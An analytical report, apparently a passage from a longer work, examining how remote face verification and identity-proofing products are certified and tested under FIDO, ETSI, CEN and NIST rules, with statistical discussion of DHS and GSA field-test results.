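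The same caution applies to iProov's IAPAR. If none of 150 attacks of one type succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence, and that figure assumes that repeated tries with one mask are independent. The result gives no limit for types of attack that the laboratory didn't try. iProov described the evaluation as "no less than 10,000 tests", but most tests in this kind of evaluation compare stored pictures, with no person or mask in front of a camera. At the Level 1 minimum, these comparisons make up 6,000 of the 8,350 tests.

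Level 1 vendors must also vouch for a FAR of 1 in 10,000 or better, using their own data. Under the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), the version that applied to iProov, the average FAR in the laboratory's bootstrap must not exceed the vendor's figure. iProov's measured rate was about twice 1 in 10,000, and Aware's, under the same rule in version 4.1, was 33 times as high. The only stated consequence is that the vendor's figure stays out of the product's metadata, so a vendor can miss this target and still receive a certificate.

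The number of comparisons determines whether iProov's result conflicts with a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the result came from one false accept in 4,800 independent comparisons, a product with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would do at least as badly in 38% of tests, but if it came from ten in 48,000, such a product would do so in only 2.5%. The certificate does not give enough information to distinguish these cases.

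Vendors also help write the rules. One of the four editors of version 4.1 came from iProov. This is normal for an industry standard, and an outside laboratory did the testing, but it is a reason to examine how demanding the limits are.

### When the vendor changes the model

iProov's certificate is valid until 24 January 2028, which is three years plus a grace period of six months. Few vendors of face checks leave their software alone for that long, since attackers keep finding new methods and vendors retrain their networks in response.

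The FIDO Alliance requires a vendor that makes a "significant update" to its software to submit an impact analysis report. The Alliance then decides whether the change is harmless, requires a delta certification (a more limited review), or requires a new certification. A delta certification does not extend the expiry date.

The policy does not define "significant", and its table of changes for face verification has no row for the most likely case, a retrained network that runs with the same phone cameras. The table for fingerprint sensors and other components that unlock a device is clearer. If a software change affects matching, the laboratory must run the new software on the data from the earlier test, provided the vendor never received that data and so couldn't have trained on it. This rule would suit face verification well, because the laboratory could measure a new matcher's FAR and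 FRR without inviting the volunteers back. It would still need them if the update changed how the app takes the selfie.

Suppose a vendor retrains its attack detector to catch a new kind of deepfake, and the product now refuses more people in dim light. If the vendor considers the update routine, it may never write the report, and the product will stay on the public list with its old FRR. If the FIDO Alliance finds out, it can suspend the certificate. It then removes the product from the list without announcing the suspension, and can revoke the certificate if the suspension lasts more than 180 days.

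The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks also lapse whenever somebody changes a weight, but a verifier can redo each one within two minutes. A new face test requires volunteers and 210 fake faces, so vendors have good reason to call an update minor. A customer should at least check that the version on offer matches the listed one, and ask whether it runs at the tested threshold. The FIDO Alliance charges for each threshold a vendor wants certified, so a vendor may have had only one tested.

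### Contradictions in the requirements

The editors of version 4.1 corrected some inconsistencies between levels, but others remain from version 4.0. The largest concerns the programme for components that unlock a device, which has four levels:

| Level | People tested | FAR limit in the table | FAR limit in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 1% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 1% |
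| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 0.01% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

At the two middle levels, the limits in the table and the text differ by a factor of 100. The table is correct, and the text has swapped the two levels. A test of 25 people cannot support a limit of 0.01%, because even a perfect result supports a limit no lower than 0.54%. Another passage in the requirements gives the same 0.54% figure for BioLevel 2.

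The other contradiction affects face verification directly. The table and one clause require Level 2 vendors to vouch for a FAR of 1 in 10,000, while a later clause makes this optional. For components that unlock a device, the claim is optional only where the laboratory tests for 1 in 10,000. At Level 2, the laboratory tests faces for 1 in 3,000, so a mandatory claim would make more sense. But a vendor who prefers to skip the work can cite the later clause.

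The requirements also conflict slightly on how many attacks a product may accept. One clause requires it to accept less than 4% of all attacks, but a note allows up to 84 out of 2,100, which is exactly 4%.

In a formal specification, someone would soon have noticed all of these problems. A solver would combine "fewer than 84" with "at most 84" and enforce the stricter limit. It would do the same with the two FAR limits, so BioLevel 2 would require at least 180 people instead of 25, which is logically sound but clearly not what the editors meant. The solver could not produce a usable result from the clauses on Level 2 vendors until somebody decided whether the claim was mandatory.

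The standard still works despite these errors because people apply it. The FIDO Alliance approves every test plan, and its staff can ask the editors what they intended. But a vendor's obligations may then depend on whom it asks. Somebody could rewrite the numerical limits as formulas in an afternoon and have a program check them for conflicts. Requirements such as a "representative" group of volunteers or a "significant" update would still need a person's judgement, however carefully the editors worded them.

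### Attackers who make an effort

The FAR in a FIDO certificate applies to impostors who simply show their own face. The requirements state this and add that the rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. For those attacks, a customer has to look at the IAPAR, but the permitted rate of 7% is less reassuring than it seems.

A certified product may allow a user up to five transactions, though the rule doesn't specify whether the count ever starts again. If a type of attack succeeds 7% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

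1 − 0.93⁵ = 0.30

or 30%. The attacker can also choose the type of attack that works best, so the stricter limit of 4% for all types together offers little protection.

The average victim is most at risk if the attempts are independent. At the other extreme, one of the 15 masks might work every time and the rest never. The product would then accept 10 of 150 attacks, which is within the limit, and further tries would not help the attacker. But one person in 15 would have no protection against that type of mask. A reader could tell which situation applies from the laboratory's log, but not from the certificate, which gives only an overall rate.

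Injection attacks get much less scrutiny. The vendor describes its protections in writing, and the laboratory checks that the description meets the requirement. Certification does not require anyone to attempt an injection attack, although the FIDO Alliance says future versions may include these tests. However, the Alliance's promotional page, *Face Verification*, lists injection attacks among the threats that certification includes testing for.

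An attacker who can feed a deepfake straight into the app doesn't need a mask, so iProov's IAPAR of 0.00% doesn't show whether the app would stop him. iProov has since had its injection detection tested separately, according to Biometric Update's *iproov certified for biometric deepfake protection with ingenium iad test*.

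## Europe's deadline for testing the detection of fake faces

TS 119 461, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), requires injection attack tests, which the FIDO certificate does not. The first tests are due by the end of 2026. The standard, *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), covers the identity checks that companies carry out before providing trust services, such as issuing certificates for electronic signatures. If a provider checks faces remotely, an accredited laboratory must test how well it detects both presentation and injection attacks, and must repeat the tests at least every two years.

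The standard has two levels, Baseline and Extended. ETSI intends Extended for services that need high confidence in a person's identity, including qualified certificates, which have a special status in EU law. The standard also affects the identity wallet. The EU's 2015 rules for the level "high" do not require testing with masks or injected video. But Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that an April 2026 regulation applies the European injection standard to the extra procedures that raise an electronic identity from "substantial" to "high".

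*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes TS 119 461 the reference standard for qualified certificates from 19 August 2027. A provider that misses the testing deadline can't claim to comply with the standard in January 2027, but the regulation won't apply to it until more than seven months later.

### Goals that providers set for themselves

Clauses 8.4.2 and 8.4.3 of the standard use four error rates. FAR and FRR measure errors in the face check's decisions about identity, and the other two measure errors by the attack detector. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks of one type that the detector classifies as real people. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real people it classifies as attacks. FIDO's IAPAR counts only attacks that the whole system accepts, so it leaves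 out a mask that passes the detector but fails the face comparison.

The standard sets no limit for any of the four. The provider writes down its own goals, which must at least match "industry best practice", and updates them as threats change. ETSI says it gives no number for APCER because technology can improve quickly. This is reasonable, since a limit written in February 2025 might already be too lenient. But without a limit, two providers' results are hard to compare, and an auditor has to decide what counts as best practice.

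ETSI suggests NIST's published results as an example reference for face matching. Error rates in those results are much higher for kiosk pictures than for visa photographs, so a provider could justify very different goals depending on which pictures it chose. ETSI suggests no comparable reference for APCER.

The goals also differ in force. In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Test results shall meet the provider's goals for FAR and APCER, but they only should meet its goals for FRR and BPCER. A hypothetical provider might get these results:

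| Rate | Provider's goal | Test result | Breaks a requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 0.01% | 0.02% | yes |
| FRR | 2% | 6% | no |
| APCER | 3% | 4% | yes |
| BPCER | 2% | 8% | no |

The provider has to improve the first and third results. If it does so by making its thresholds stricter, the other two will get worse. Even if those two stay at the rates shown, the provider could comply while turning away about 13.5% of genuine users, assuming the two kinds of refusal are independent.

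ETSI notes that both FRR and BPCER affect user-friendliness and can therefore affect security indirectly, but it doesn't explain how. One way is through the staff who review flagged cases. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are attackers and the detector flags them all. With a BPCER of 1%, it also flags about 100 genuine people, so one flagged case in six is an attack. With a BPCER of 8%, it flags about 800 genuine people, and only one case in 41 is an attack. Reviewers then have nearly seven times as many cases and good reason to expect each one to be a false alarm. The provider may also respond to complaints by loosening the threshold or allowing more retries. The standard requires an upper limit on retries but lets the provider set it.

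The Commission's regulation adds a rule that providers of fully automated checks must derive their FAR and FRR targets from a risk analysis. These targets can't be looser than those for checks that involve staff. Providers must also "maintain" both targets. This could mean that FRR results have to stay within the target, which would make ease of use a binding requirement, or merely that providers have to keep the target up to date.

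Face matching also gets less outside scrutiny than attack detection. Clause 8.4.3 requires only systematic testing under a general ISO standard. It doesn't require an accredited laboratory, so a provider can measure its own false acceptance rate (FAR). The clause also sets no date, although *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) lists matcher performance among the subjects of the deadline.

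### How a laboratory tests injection attacks

For injection attacks, the laboratory follows *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization. In this specification, an attack combines a method of getting video into the system with the video itself, which might be a replayed recording, an altered recording or a synthetic face. Baseline requires a test at the Substantial level, and Extended requires one at the High level.

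The specification's editor, Kévin Carta, directs CLR Labs, a French laboratory that sells these tests. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, outlines the procedure:

1. The laboratory prepares a set of attacks. The level determines how many it must try and how many days it must spend.
2. If an attack gets past the system, the laboratory has identified a weakness.
3. The laboratory repeats the attack. If it works again, the weakness is exploitable.
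4. The laboratory rates the attack by the effort it takes. The factors include time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the victim's biometric data.

Whether a product passes depends on these ratings. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the American laboratory iBeta, iBeta's standards expert David Yambay says he believes that Substantial covers attacks rated up to 39 and High covers those up to 49. A product would then pass at High if the laboratory found no repeatable attack rated 49 or lower, even if an attack that took more effort succeeded. At Substantial, a tester might use software that imitates a camera, while at High the tester may also modify the phone's operating system.

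Suppose a laboratory finds an attack rated 44, so the product fails at High but passes at Substantial. A year later, somebody releases a free tool that automates most of the attack, and the rating drops to 36. The unchanged product would now fail at Substantial too. Yambay considers this an advantage because the method keeps up with technology without anyone rewriting the levels. But an old pass can overstate how much effort an attacker needs today.

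The specification also covers tests with genuine users, which would expose a detector that rejected every video. It excludes videos that the system rejects for poor quality, so a laboratory can't improve a product's result by submitting blurred deepfakes.

Testers using this method can miss attacks that rarely succeed. If an attack works 1% of the time and the laboratory tries it 50 times, there is a 61% chance that every attempt fails. A fraudster with 1,000 stolen identities could still expect ten successes, even with a limit on retries, because he needs only one attempt per identity. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* that injection attacks scale this way. A program can inject videos automatically, whereas a person has to hold each mask up to a camera.

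### How a laboratory tests masks and screens

For presentation attacks, the standard requires the provider to measure APCER and BPCER systematically under ISO/IEC 30107-3, using up-to-date collections of attacks. It also requires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the detector under ISO/IEC 19989-3.

StandICT.eu's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems Part 3* describes the second of these standards as an application of ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, a general framework for evaluating the security of IT products. The tester looks for weaknesses in the particular product and tries to exploit them. The product fails if an attack within the agreed attack potential succeeds. Attack potential is a measure of the expertise, resources and time an attacker would need. FIDO, by contrast, allows up to 7% of the attacks of one type to succeed.

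ETSI names a level for the injection test but not for this one. Its rules on risk assessment require providers to consider attackers with moderate potential for Baseline and high potential for Extended, so a laboratory would probably use those levels. The clause also requires the accredited laboratory to evaluate the detector, but doesn't explicitly require the detector to pass. An auditor would surely object to a failed evaluation, but a provider could argue that it had complied.

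*Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published with its German counterpart in July 2025, concludes that the current wording of requirements leaves room for interpretation during audits. As a result, certificates from different countries may not mean the same thing. The agencies also found that test specifications were neither widely available nor harmonised across Europe.

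### Published results

Several providers have announced passes under CEN/TS 18099. In June 2025, CLR Labs certified the French company Unissey at the Substantial level, according to Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reported in October that an Idemia Public Security product had blocked every attack in a test by the laboratory BixeLab. In November, Persona (2026) announced that its Android software had passed at the High level.

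These are good results, but the tested attacks are not a random sample of what fraudsters will try, so blocking all of them doesn't establish an error rate for real use. Companies also have little reason to announce a failure, so the announcements don't show how often products fail. Unissey's pass is sufficient for Baseline but not for Extended. Persona's applies to Android, so a customer can't assume that the same check is as strong on an iPhone or in a web browser, where video reaches the software by a different route.

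Other companies have had their whole identity proofing process assessed. Biometric Update's *IDnow earns early certification for eIDAS 2.0 biometric identity verification* reported in August 2025 that IDnow complied with TS 119 461 at the Extended level. In November 2025, an accredited body certified Namirial against the same version of the standard, as Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* reported. Such an assessment covers much more than the face check, including staff training and record keeping. The laboratory tests aren't due until the end of 2026, so a 2025 certificate doesn't by itself show that a laboratory had tried to inject video into the system.

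### Fakes that appear after the test

The main objection to the deadline is that passing a test against known attacks is weak evidence that a product will detect next year's generated video. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, makes the general point that certification shows which version and configuration an assessor evaluated, not whether the product is secure today.

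The objection is weaker for some defences than for others. A fraudster with a deepfake video still has to show it to the camera or inject it. Carta distinguishes defences that block these routes into the system from those that examine the video for signs of manipulation. A better video generator makes the second kind less reliable but doesn't affect the first. For example, an app that reliably detects when its video isn't coming from the phone's camera can reject an injected deepfake, however convincing the face is.

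A camera that signed each frame with a secret key would strengthen this defence considerably. The rule "accept only frames with a valid signature" is precise enough for a formal proof, like the rules for the wallet's messages. The European Association for Biometrics considers such signing technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Signing also wouldn't stop someone from holding a screen in front of the camera, so the provider would still need a learned detector for presentation attacks.

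ETSI relies partly on repeat testing for the defences that examine the video. A provider that passes in November 2026 needs no further laboratory test until November 2028. If a new kind of fake defeats its detector in February 2027, the pass will remain current for another 21 months.

ETSI also requires providers to monitor threats and constantly update their detectors. This is probably its most useful safeguard, because a good provider can respond within days. But clause 8.4.2 requires no new laboratory test after an update, so the detector in use may soon differ from the one that passed. A detector updated to catch a new fake could also start missing fakes it used to catch. For presentation attacks, the clause requires systematic testing between laboratory visits, which should reveal this problem, but it has no equivalent rule for injection attacks.

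Monitoring is also limited because a provider can add a fake to its test collection only if somebody has recognised it as a fake. Videos that completely fool the detector are recorded as ordinary customers, perhaps until a victim complains about a loan she never took out. The provider's measured APCER could therefore improve while the true rate gets worse.

The last safeguard is a human reviewer. At the Extended level, the standard allows two ways of combining staff with automatic face matching, which have opposite effects on security. In the first, the reviewer and the software both compare the faces, and the provider must stop the process if they disagree. In the second, the reviewer compares them only when the software doesn't find a reliable match.

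Suppose the software accepts 5% of a new kind of fake and refuses 3% of genuine users, while a reviewer accepts 20% of the fakes and refuses 2% of genuine users. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows:

| Arrangement | Fakes accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 5% | 3% |
| Both must accept | 1% | 4.9% |
| Reviewer decides when the software finds no match | 24% | 0.06% |

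In the last arrangement, the reviewer never sees the 5% of fakes that the software accepts, and may accept some of the others. The figure of 24% is a worst case, because the separate attack detection should remove many fakes before they reach a reviewer. But the arrangement mainly makes the check more convenient for genuine users, and a customer who hears that "a human checks difficult cases" shouldn't take it as protection against deepfakes.

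Even when the reviewer sees every case, the reviewer's errors may not be independent of the software's. ETSI requires reviewers to compare facial features against a defined list, and a good deepfake reproduces the victim's features. The French and German agencies warn that injected video may escape both human and automated checks.

### Laboratories, providers and the next standards

Laboratories are more ready than they were when the two agencies wrote. iBeta began offering the injection test in June 2026, and Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, reported in September that the number of qualified laboratories was increasing. Providers seem to be further behind. In October, less than three months before the deadline, Burt still described the companies with confirmed compliance as "exclusive ranks". Some late providers may be able to use technology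 from a supplier that has already passed, but they would need the version and platform that the laboratory tested.

The standards are also about to change. ETSI is turning TS 119 461 into a full European standard, EN 319 461, and Innovatrics' *ETSI TS 119 461* describes the July 2026 version as a draft under review. CEN approved its injection specification provisionally, for an initial three years from late 2024, and an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. The successor's first draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), says the standard will have deeper requirements for security testing. In June 2026, ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed it as a working draft. iBeta expects publication in 2027, although Yambay says many details are under discussion and the group wants to clarify parts of the European version.

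One proposal for the new standard is a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise. This would make results easier to compare, but vendors could prepare for the listed methods and neglect others. The list would therefore work best if laboratories also had to spend time on attacks of their own choosing. Standards bodies are also considering a separate project on deepfakes. *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, from the British standards company BSI, describes a proposed framework for testing and reporting how well biometric systems detect deepfakes.

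The largest gap concerns documents. In July 2025, the French and German agencies found no standard for testing whether a remote check can recognise a forged identity document on video. Many security features, such as raised printing and inks that react to ultraviolet light, are designed for an inspector holding the document, and a phone camera can't capture them properly. FinTech Global's *Three blind spots that could derail QTSPs before 2027* (2026) reports that many existing document-based methods fall short of the updated ETSI standard and that generative AI has made convincing forgeries much cheaper. The Commission's regulation requires an accredited laboratory or national authority to test certain document checks by 19 August 2027, so somebody has to develop a test method before then.

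The agencies recommend reading the document's chip wherever possible, but some countries' laws restrict this. Without the chip, even a perfect detector of fake faces wouldn't stop a fraudster whose forged passport has his own photo.

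## United States identity guidelines and field tests of remote identity checks

The United States government runs the kind of document test that the French and German agencies found missing in Europe. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests vendors' software on smartphone pictures of genuine and counterfeit identity documents and measures the error rates itself, as Singal (2026) describes in *Inside DHS's RIVR*. DHS also tests selfie matching and attack detection. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, tested complete checks on almost 4,000 people who used their own phones. Those checks rejected far more genuine users than the official limits on face matching would suggest.

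### Limits for enrolling and for logging in

The official limits come from NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines. NIST (2025) released the current revision in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments. One volume covers identity proofing, which happens when somebody enrols, and another covers authentication, which happens each time she logs in afterwards. Temoshok and colleagues set different limits in the two volumes:

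| | Identity proofing | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | at most 1% | below 5% (recommended) |
| Other route for people the face check fails | trained staff (recommended) | a non-biometric option (required) |

Two things partly offset the looser figure for logging in. Temoshok and colleagues allow a face check at login only in combination with a physical device, and they point out that a wrongly refused user can often try again or use another method. They also recommend that fewer than 7% of presentation attacks succeed, which is close to FIDO's limit for a single type of attack.

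The groups in the false match rule must include sex and skin tone wherever these affect performance, and the operator has to meet the limit with one fixed threshold for everybody. Suppose a threshold of 0.50 gives a false match rate of 1 in 20,000 among men and 1 in 4,000 among women. The operator has to raise the threshold until the rate for women falls to the limit of 1 in 10,000, and the system then wrongly refuses more people of both sexes.

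The rule doesn't limit differences in wrongful refusals between groups, because the recommended 5% maximum applies to all users together. If darker-skinned users made up a fifth of the total, a system could wrongly refuse 12% of them and 2% of lighter-skinned users and still average 4%.

After its first tests, DHS recommended choosing document-check systems with error rates below 10%. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that NIST included this recommendation in the new revision of its guidelines. The 10% limit is ten times the 1% that NIST allows for false non-matches at enrolment, and a new user has to pass both the document check and the biometric match.

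### What a Kantara assessor can check

The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that also certifies services in Britain, certifies providers against the guidelines. It published its criteria for identity proofing in March 2026 and later added criteria for logging in, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Kantara says the criteria turn NIST's requirements into "things an assessor can check".

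An assessor can check some requirements directly, such as whether a service applies the same threshold to everyone, whether users can log in without a face check, and whether the system imposes a delay after too many failed attempts. Error rates are harder to check, because testing a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of comparisons. For these, an assessor will almost always have to rely on a laboratory's report, which may cover only the matcher.

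NIST's new revision adds requirements for detecting injection attacks. Certificates issued under the previous revision remain valid, however, and providers that hold them can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to meet the new requirements. A provider that passed under the old rules in early 2026 could therefore keep its certificate until 2029 without an assessor examining its defences against injected video.

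### The matcher by itself

NIST runs one of the largest tests of face matchers in the world. Vendors submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on stored pictures, including visa photographs, border photographs and police mugshots. NIST then reports false non-matches at a fixed false match rate, broken down by country of origin, age and gender. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this evaluation leaves out the user interface, the document check and attack detection.

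Even without these, the median algorithm in the October 2026 results missed 0.78% of genuine pairs with visa photographs and 13.17% with kiosk pictures.

### How DHS tests the three components

DHS has run two series of tests at its Maryland Test Facility, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) followed by the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). RIVR ran from July 2025 to January 2026, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise*. Both series tested selfie matching, document checks and attack detection separately and kept the vendors anonymous, though several vendors have since identified themselves.

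Matching went best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that RIVR involved 1,632 volunteers, three phone models and systems from 16 vendors. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each error rate. Paravision, one of the vendors, gives the minimum as a false non-match rate of 5% and a false match rate of 0.05%, and the goals as 1% and 0.01%, in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met every minimum standard and five met every goal, but three rejected more than half of the genuine users. A scientist at the test facility suggested that bad configuration or trouble processing the images might explain such failures.

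In the earlier series, 55% of the errors in the matching test occurred while the software was extracting the face from the picture of the document, so a better matcher would not have prevented them.

In the same tests, when DHS paired impostors with victims from the same demographic group, the median RIVR system made 11 times as many false matches. The vendor Shufti says its system made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000, although its rate for impostors in general was below 1 in 10,000. NIST's limit on the false match rate covers only impostors who make no special effort to find a victim who looks like them.

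Document checks did much worse. After RIVTD, DHS withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* quotes Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometrics centre, as saying only that they "were quite large". The RIVR figures are public, and Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports them for the seven systems. Only one met the minimum standards for both genuine and fake documents. Another refused 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes, so a forged licence was at least three times as likely to pass as a real one.

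It isn't clear how widely these rates apply. Biometric Update mentions documents from Maryland and California, while Microblink, which took part, reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. The difference matters because DHS had found in RIVTD that a system's performance depends on which state issued the document.

Active attack detectors require the user to do something, such as blink or turn her head, while passive ones only analyse a picture or video. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on 18 attack detectors. The table compares these detectors with the document checks and shows how many systems met DHS's minimum standard.

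| Component | Systems | Refused few enough genuine users | Accepted few enough fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Active attack detectors | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Passive attack detectors | 12 | 8 | 1 |

Most passive detectors were convenient but let too many attacks through. Paravision's was the exception. It refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, accepted 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia Public Security's active detector refused 4.8% of genuine users, accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds. Another active detector stopped every attack but refused about 6% of genuine users, one percentage point over the limit.

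Age mattered too. In RIVTD, active detectors failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over.

DHS also calculated how the components would perform together, and SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports the results for 3,024 combinations of a document check, a matcher and an attack detector. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Vemury said that about 5% accepted at least 90% of genuine users. SAIC, the contractor whose scientists work on these tests, sells testing services, so it has an interest in stressing how badly untested systems perform, but the figures come from DHS.

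The document checks probably caused most of the losses in the median combination. More than half of the matchers in RIVTD recognised over 99% of genuine users, and the median passive detector refused none of them.

### Dim rooms and unassisted selfies

A detector's error rate also depends on where people use the detector. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors with 634 volunteers and three phone models. The vendors had set their products to refuse 1% of genuine users. A detector passed if it refused fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

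Seven of the nine detectors passed in office lighting with a staff member guiding each volunteer. Four passed when volunteers followed instructions on the screen and an app took the picture automatically. Only one passed in near darkness with a staff member helping. One detector rejected almost nobody in office lighting, but in near darkness it rejected 4% of people on a Samsung phone and 66% on an iPhone.

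Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the test conditions from differences between products and phones. The model predicts that a detector refusing 1.4% of genuine users in the office would refuse 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Automation may not fully explain the first increase, because the lighting in the automatic test also differed in colour and direction.

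People who enrol at home usually have no staff member beside them, and many do it in the evening. The vendors' 1% setting was realistic for the office, but a provider who used it to plan staffing for refused customers would probably need several times more people than it had planned for.

### Complete checks on people's own phones

GSA's equity study tested whole products in everyday conditions. The government has required federal agencies to follow NIST's guidelines since 2019, and GSA wanted to know whether remote identity proofing would prevent some groups from using public services. Fatima and colleagues analysed the results for 3,991 people who took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Each person photographed an identity card and took a selfie for five products in random order. The researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to exclude fraud, so nearly all the refusals were mistakes.

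| Product (alias) | Genuine users refused | Groups that differed from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | none found |
| Badger | 14.3% | none found |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | none found |

Three of the five products used matchers that NIST had evaluated. Even the best of the five refused 10.5% of genuine users, so all three refused at least ten times the share that NIST allows a matcher to miss.

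The results are hard to use for procurement because they identify vendors only by alias. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) found that GSA's privacy assessment for the study named six companies, including Socure, Jumio and LexisNexis, but found nothing linking them to the aliases.

A result of "none found" also doesn't rule out a difference between groups. The researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times to estimate how far a group's refusal rate could stray from the average by chance. For Dingo the margin was 5.5 percentage points, so they treated any group with a rate between 10.3% and 21.3% as equal to the rest. For Badger it was 7.9 points, so a group refused 22% of the time would have counted as fairly treated even though the average was 14.3%. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants. Their refusal rates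 came close to the upper margin for three other products, and a larger sample might have shown a difference there too.

The overall rates could be wrong in either direction. The analysis left out people who abandoned the study, who may have found the technology harder to use. But participants never learned whether they had passed, so those who were refused didn't know to try again, as a real customer would. The published results also don't show how many fraudsters each product would have accepted, so we can't tell whether Marmot is the best of the five or just lenient.

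Fatima and colleagues argue that an error rate above 10% must be judged against the alternatives. A visit to an office is less convenient, and asking for a name, birth date and social security number is easier to defeat. This is a fair defence of remote checks as one option among several, but it is weaker when people have no practical alternative, such as when the nearest office has closed.

### Multiplying the stages

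A matcher's error rate covers only people who reach the matcher with two usable pictures. Others may not get that far because the light is dim, their licence is scratched, or their old phone won't focus at close range. The page may also time out while they look for their glasses, or they may give up, which Vemury says legitimate users do when a process becomes too difficult.

Suppose 1,000 genuine users apply to a service. Its document check refuses 10% of them and its matcher refuses 1%, the highest rates the guidelines allow. Its attack detector refuses 5%, which is DHS's minimum standard for active detectors. The other two rates in the table are assumptions.

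| Stage | Pass rate | People left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes usable photographs | 97% | 970 | 30 |
| Document check accepts the licence | 90% | 873 | 97 |
| Attack detector accepts the selfie | 95% | 829 | 44 |
| Matcher accepts the two faces | 99% | 821 | 8 |
| Finishes without a timeout or giving up | 95% | 780 | 41 |

The share who succeed is the product of the five pass rates:

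0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.78

Of the 220 genuine users who fail, eight fail because of the matcher. A perfect matcher would raise the success rate only from 78.0% to 78.8%, while halving the document check's refusals would raise it to 82.3%.

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the stages fail independently. If the same people fail at several stages, for example because a bad camera spoils both the document picture and the selfie, more people get through. The overall success rate is at most 90%, the rate of the worst stage, and at least 76%, the rate if no two stages fail the same person and the losses add up.

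The larger the share of failures due to chance, the more a second attempt helps. If every failure were random, two attempts would get 95% of people through, but someone with a scratched licence can fail again for the same reason. GSA planned to find out which step rejected the most people and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones did better, which would help distinguish random failures from persistent ones.

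If 100 fraudsters and 9,900 genuine users applied and the service refused every fraudster, only one in 23 refused applicants would be a fraudster. An agency that treated refused applicants as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

### Security depends on the easiest way in

Every extra stage costs some genuine users, but it doesn't necessarily stop a fraudster, who only needs to defeat the stages that stand in his way. With a forged licence that carries his own photograph, he passes the attack detector and the matcher as easily as any genuine user. If the service uses the document check that accepted 13.8% of fakes, and the attack detector and matcher from the example, his chance of success is

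0.138 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.13

or about one in eight. That is 1,300 times the false match rate that NIST permits, and improving the matcher would make no difference. DHS worked with a forensic laboratory to obtain its fakes, so they may have been better than the average forgery, though a fraudster can also buy a good one.

The same document check would be a sensible choice for a provider that cared only about convenience, because it refused so few genuine documents. With Paravision's matcher, which missed fewer than 0.08% of genuine users, and its passive detector, it would let through about 98.8% of genuine users:

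0.994 × 0.995 × 0.9992 = 0.988

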